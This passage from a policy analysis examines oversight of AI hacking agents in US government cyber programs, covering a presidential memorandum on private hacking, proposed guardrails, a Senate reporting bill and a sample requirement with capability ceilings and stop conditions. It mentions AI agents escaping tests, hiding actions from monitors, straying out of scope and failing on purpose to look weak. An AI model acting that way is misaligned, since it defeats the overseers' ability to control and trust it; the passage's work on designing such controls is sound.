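A smaller program shows what written limits on offensive work can look like. President Trump issued a memorandum on August 12, 2026 (IST, *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026) that allows private American companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The Justice and Homeland Security departments run the program, not the military, but the companies may secretly enter other people's computers and damage or destroy what they find there, much as a military hacking unit does.

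The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets several limits:

- Two directors, one from each department, review every operation and approve it in writing.
- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force or armed attack under international law.
- A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.
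- The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

The ban on deadly operations is closer to a risk threshold than to a capability threshold, but its term "likely" is vague, so an operation with a one-in-ten chance of shutting down a hospital's equipment might be allowed.

The memorandum does not limit how capable companies' tools can be, and it does not mention AI agents. The directors must report on the program every year to two White House officials, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds.

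Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes eight guardrails in case companies use AI agents in the program.

| Proposed guardrail | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on realistic, secure simulated networks before use | Companies could not try out a new agent on a real target | Who runs the tests, and which results count as failure |
| Certification by senior officials and political leaders, with notice and reasons to Congress | Named people would answer for each decision, and Congress would hear about refusals too | The people who certify an agent may want the operation to go ahead |
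| Real-time monitoring | Operators could catch a straying agent early | Agents may hide what they are doing |
| Built-in ways to restrain an agent or shut it down | Operators could end a bad run quickly | Someone has to notice the problem and decide to act |
| Detailed, tamper-proof logs | Investigators could trust the record | Outsiders may never see it |
| A narrower set of targets | A mistake would be less likely to start a wider conflict | An agent could still leave its assigned target |
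| Stronger penalties | Carelessness would cost a company more | Penalties come after the harm |
| Stricter reports on agents that exceed their limits, including to Congress | The government could not keep known failures to itself | Nobody reports a failure that nobody notices |

The second guardrail comes closest to separating danger from performance. Senior officials would certify that an agent is fit for the job, and political leaders would separately certify that using it is appropriate, so an agent could pass every technical test and still be rejected.

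Just Security would allow the guardrails to change as methods for controlling AI agents improve. That is a better reason to relax them than an agent's growing skill. But none of the eight guardrails sets a capability ceiling or gives the testers a budget or supervisor outside the program.

### The Senate bill on AI contractors

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon to learn more about its AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill mainly covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

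These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights. They would also have to disclose when a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that it was material.

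The bill would require a supplier to tell the Pentagon if its agents had broken out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. This would fill a gap, because the rules would apply to behavior in the company's own laboratory, which a buyer's acceptance test would miss.

The bill would leave three other gaps. Project Griffin's contracts are far too small to bring a supplier under the rules, even though they are for agents that act on Army networks. A company can report only what it knows, and Anthropic could not directly see how the military was using Claude Gov. The reports would go to the Pentagon, which is also the customer. It could use them to demand better security, but a report of dangerous ability might equally interest the people there who buy hacking tools.

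In June, Gillibrand introduced a broader bill on military AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, it would also require contractors to report incidents within 72 hours or seven days, and the defense secretary to notify the armed services committees within another seven days. That would be a significant improvement, because Congress could act on a warning that the buyer preferred to ignore. The bill had no cosponsors.

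### Separate documents and an outside veto

Several remedies could keep a danger threshold from becoming a military requirement, and they work best together.

The simplest proposal is to write two documents. The military command would own the requirement, which describes the job and the lowest acceptable performance. An office outside the program would own the danger document, which describes the threat, the capability threshold and the safeguards a model needs above it. If the two documents conflicted, the stricter would apply until someone senior to both offices resolved the conflict in writing. This would prevent the command from raising a danger threshold to accommodate a promising model that had crossed it. But the command would still see the danger scores, and it might prefer the supplier with the highest score.

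Both offices should also fix their thresholds before testing. Apollo Research, which sells expertise in tests of deception and control, recommends that military test plans specify acceptable failure rates for such tests in advance. This would help most with unclear results, such as five successes in ten attempts. The plan could require more attempts after such a result and keep the safeguards in place meanwhile. Deciding in advance would stop officials from choosing a convenient interpretation later, but the threshold could still be poorly chosen, and officials cannot set thresholds for dangers they have not thought of.

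The evaluator needs funding and a superior that the program does not control. The defense legislation that Apollo describes puts a new model assessment team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. That office also promotes the use of AI, so the team might not be independent even if its technical work is good. Congress could instead fund an evaluator directly and set its minimum budget as a share of the program's spending, so that funding for testing grows with the program. However, experienced evaluators are scarce, and many may later want to work for the companies they evaluate.

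Someone outside a program must also have the authority to stop it. In the private hacking program, the two directors who approve operations also run the program, so they have reason to keep it busy. A better arrangement would let the evaluator suspend a model for a short period, such as 14 days. A named official outside the program would then have to lift or extend the suspension and give written reasons. The evaluator would be a government office, so NSPM-11's ban on suppliers disabling military systems would not prevent this. The president could still overrule anyone in the executive branch, and the only bodies fully outside it, Congress and the courts, are slow to act.

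Classified reports to Congress would at least make an override visible to people who can withhold money. The reports should include the test plan, every result and any change to a threshold, because a summary written by the program could leave out the important part. But committee members cannot discuss secret findings in public, and they may want to win the race as much as the Pentagon does. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the Commission's twelve members, who voted unanimously for its report. An unclassified version of the reports to Congress, with the number of models tested and suspended, would give outsiders something to check.

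### A sample requirement, rewritten

A military command might ask for a hacking agent in the new format of task, conditions and standard. The task is to move from an ordinary office computer to a particular server. The conditions are a simulated corporate network of 20 machines with active defenders. The standard is to reach the server undetected in at least half of all attempts. This hypothetical requirement always favors a more capable agent and does not cover what else the agent does on the way to the server.

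The version below adds a capability ceiling, a scope limit and a stop condition.

| Part | Wording | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement | The agent reaches the server undetected in at least 61 of 100 attempts, using only publicly known flaws | The option of accepting a model after a few good demonstrations |
| Capability ceiling | The agent, as delivered, fails in all of 36 attempts to find and exploit unknown flaws in fully updated software | Access to many of the best-defended networks |
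| Scope limit | The agent never tries to reach a machine outside a permitted list in 368 attempts, and a barrier it does not control blocks any later try | Useful targets that the agent discovers along the way |
| Stop condition | The agent stops if it tests the barrier, loses contact with its operator for ten minutes or produces a log that disagrees with network records. An official outside the program must approve a restart | Long operations without contact, and some stealth |

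With the same 95% intervals as before, these results would put the agent's true success rate above 50%, its success rate with unknown flaws below 10%, and its rate of straying below 1%.

Testing would take time and money. If the 100 attempts also counted toward the 368, the buyer would need 404 in total. AISI allows 100 million tokens for each attempt on its networks, so 404 attempts could use about 40 billion tokens. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days, and it would be hard to finish the testing in that time.

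The scope limit would be hard to meet. With a clear instruction, Astra went out of scope in 0.4% of AISI's simulated runs. An agent with that rate would have less than a one-in-four chance of completing 368 attempts without a violation. Relying on the barrier alone would be risky for a buyer, because an agent that often tests the barrier may eventually find a way through.

The capability ceiling is the hardest part to satisfy, because the abilities it limits tend to improve along with the required ones, as they did in Mythos Preview. There may be no model that meets both the requirement and the ceiling. The ceiling therefore applies to the agent as delivered, so a supplier could meet it by blocking certain work or handing it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But anyone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards, so the security rules in the danger document should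 reflect what the model can do without them.

The ceiling also gives the supplier a reason to make the agent look weak. The outside evaluator should therefore run those 36 attempts, with tools and prompts at least as good as those the supplier used to meet the minimum requirement. Even then, a model might fail on purpose, as Astra did when told to, so 36 failures would be weaker evidence than calculated.

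A commander could reasonably object that an enemy's agents will have no such ceiling. For some missions, getting into a hardened network may be worth the added danger. The command could then ask for a higher ceiling, but the owner of the danger document would have to approve the change and specify the extra safeguards it required.
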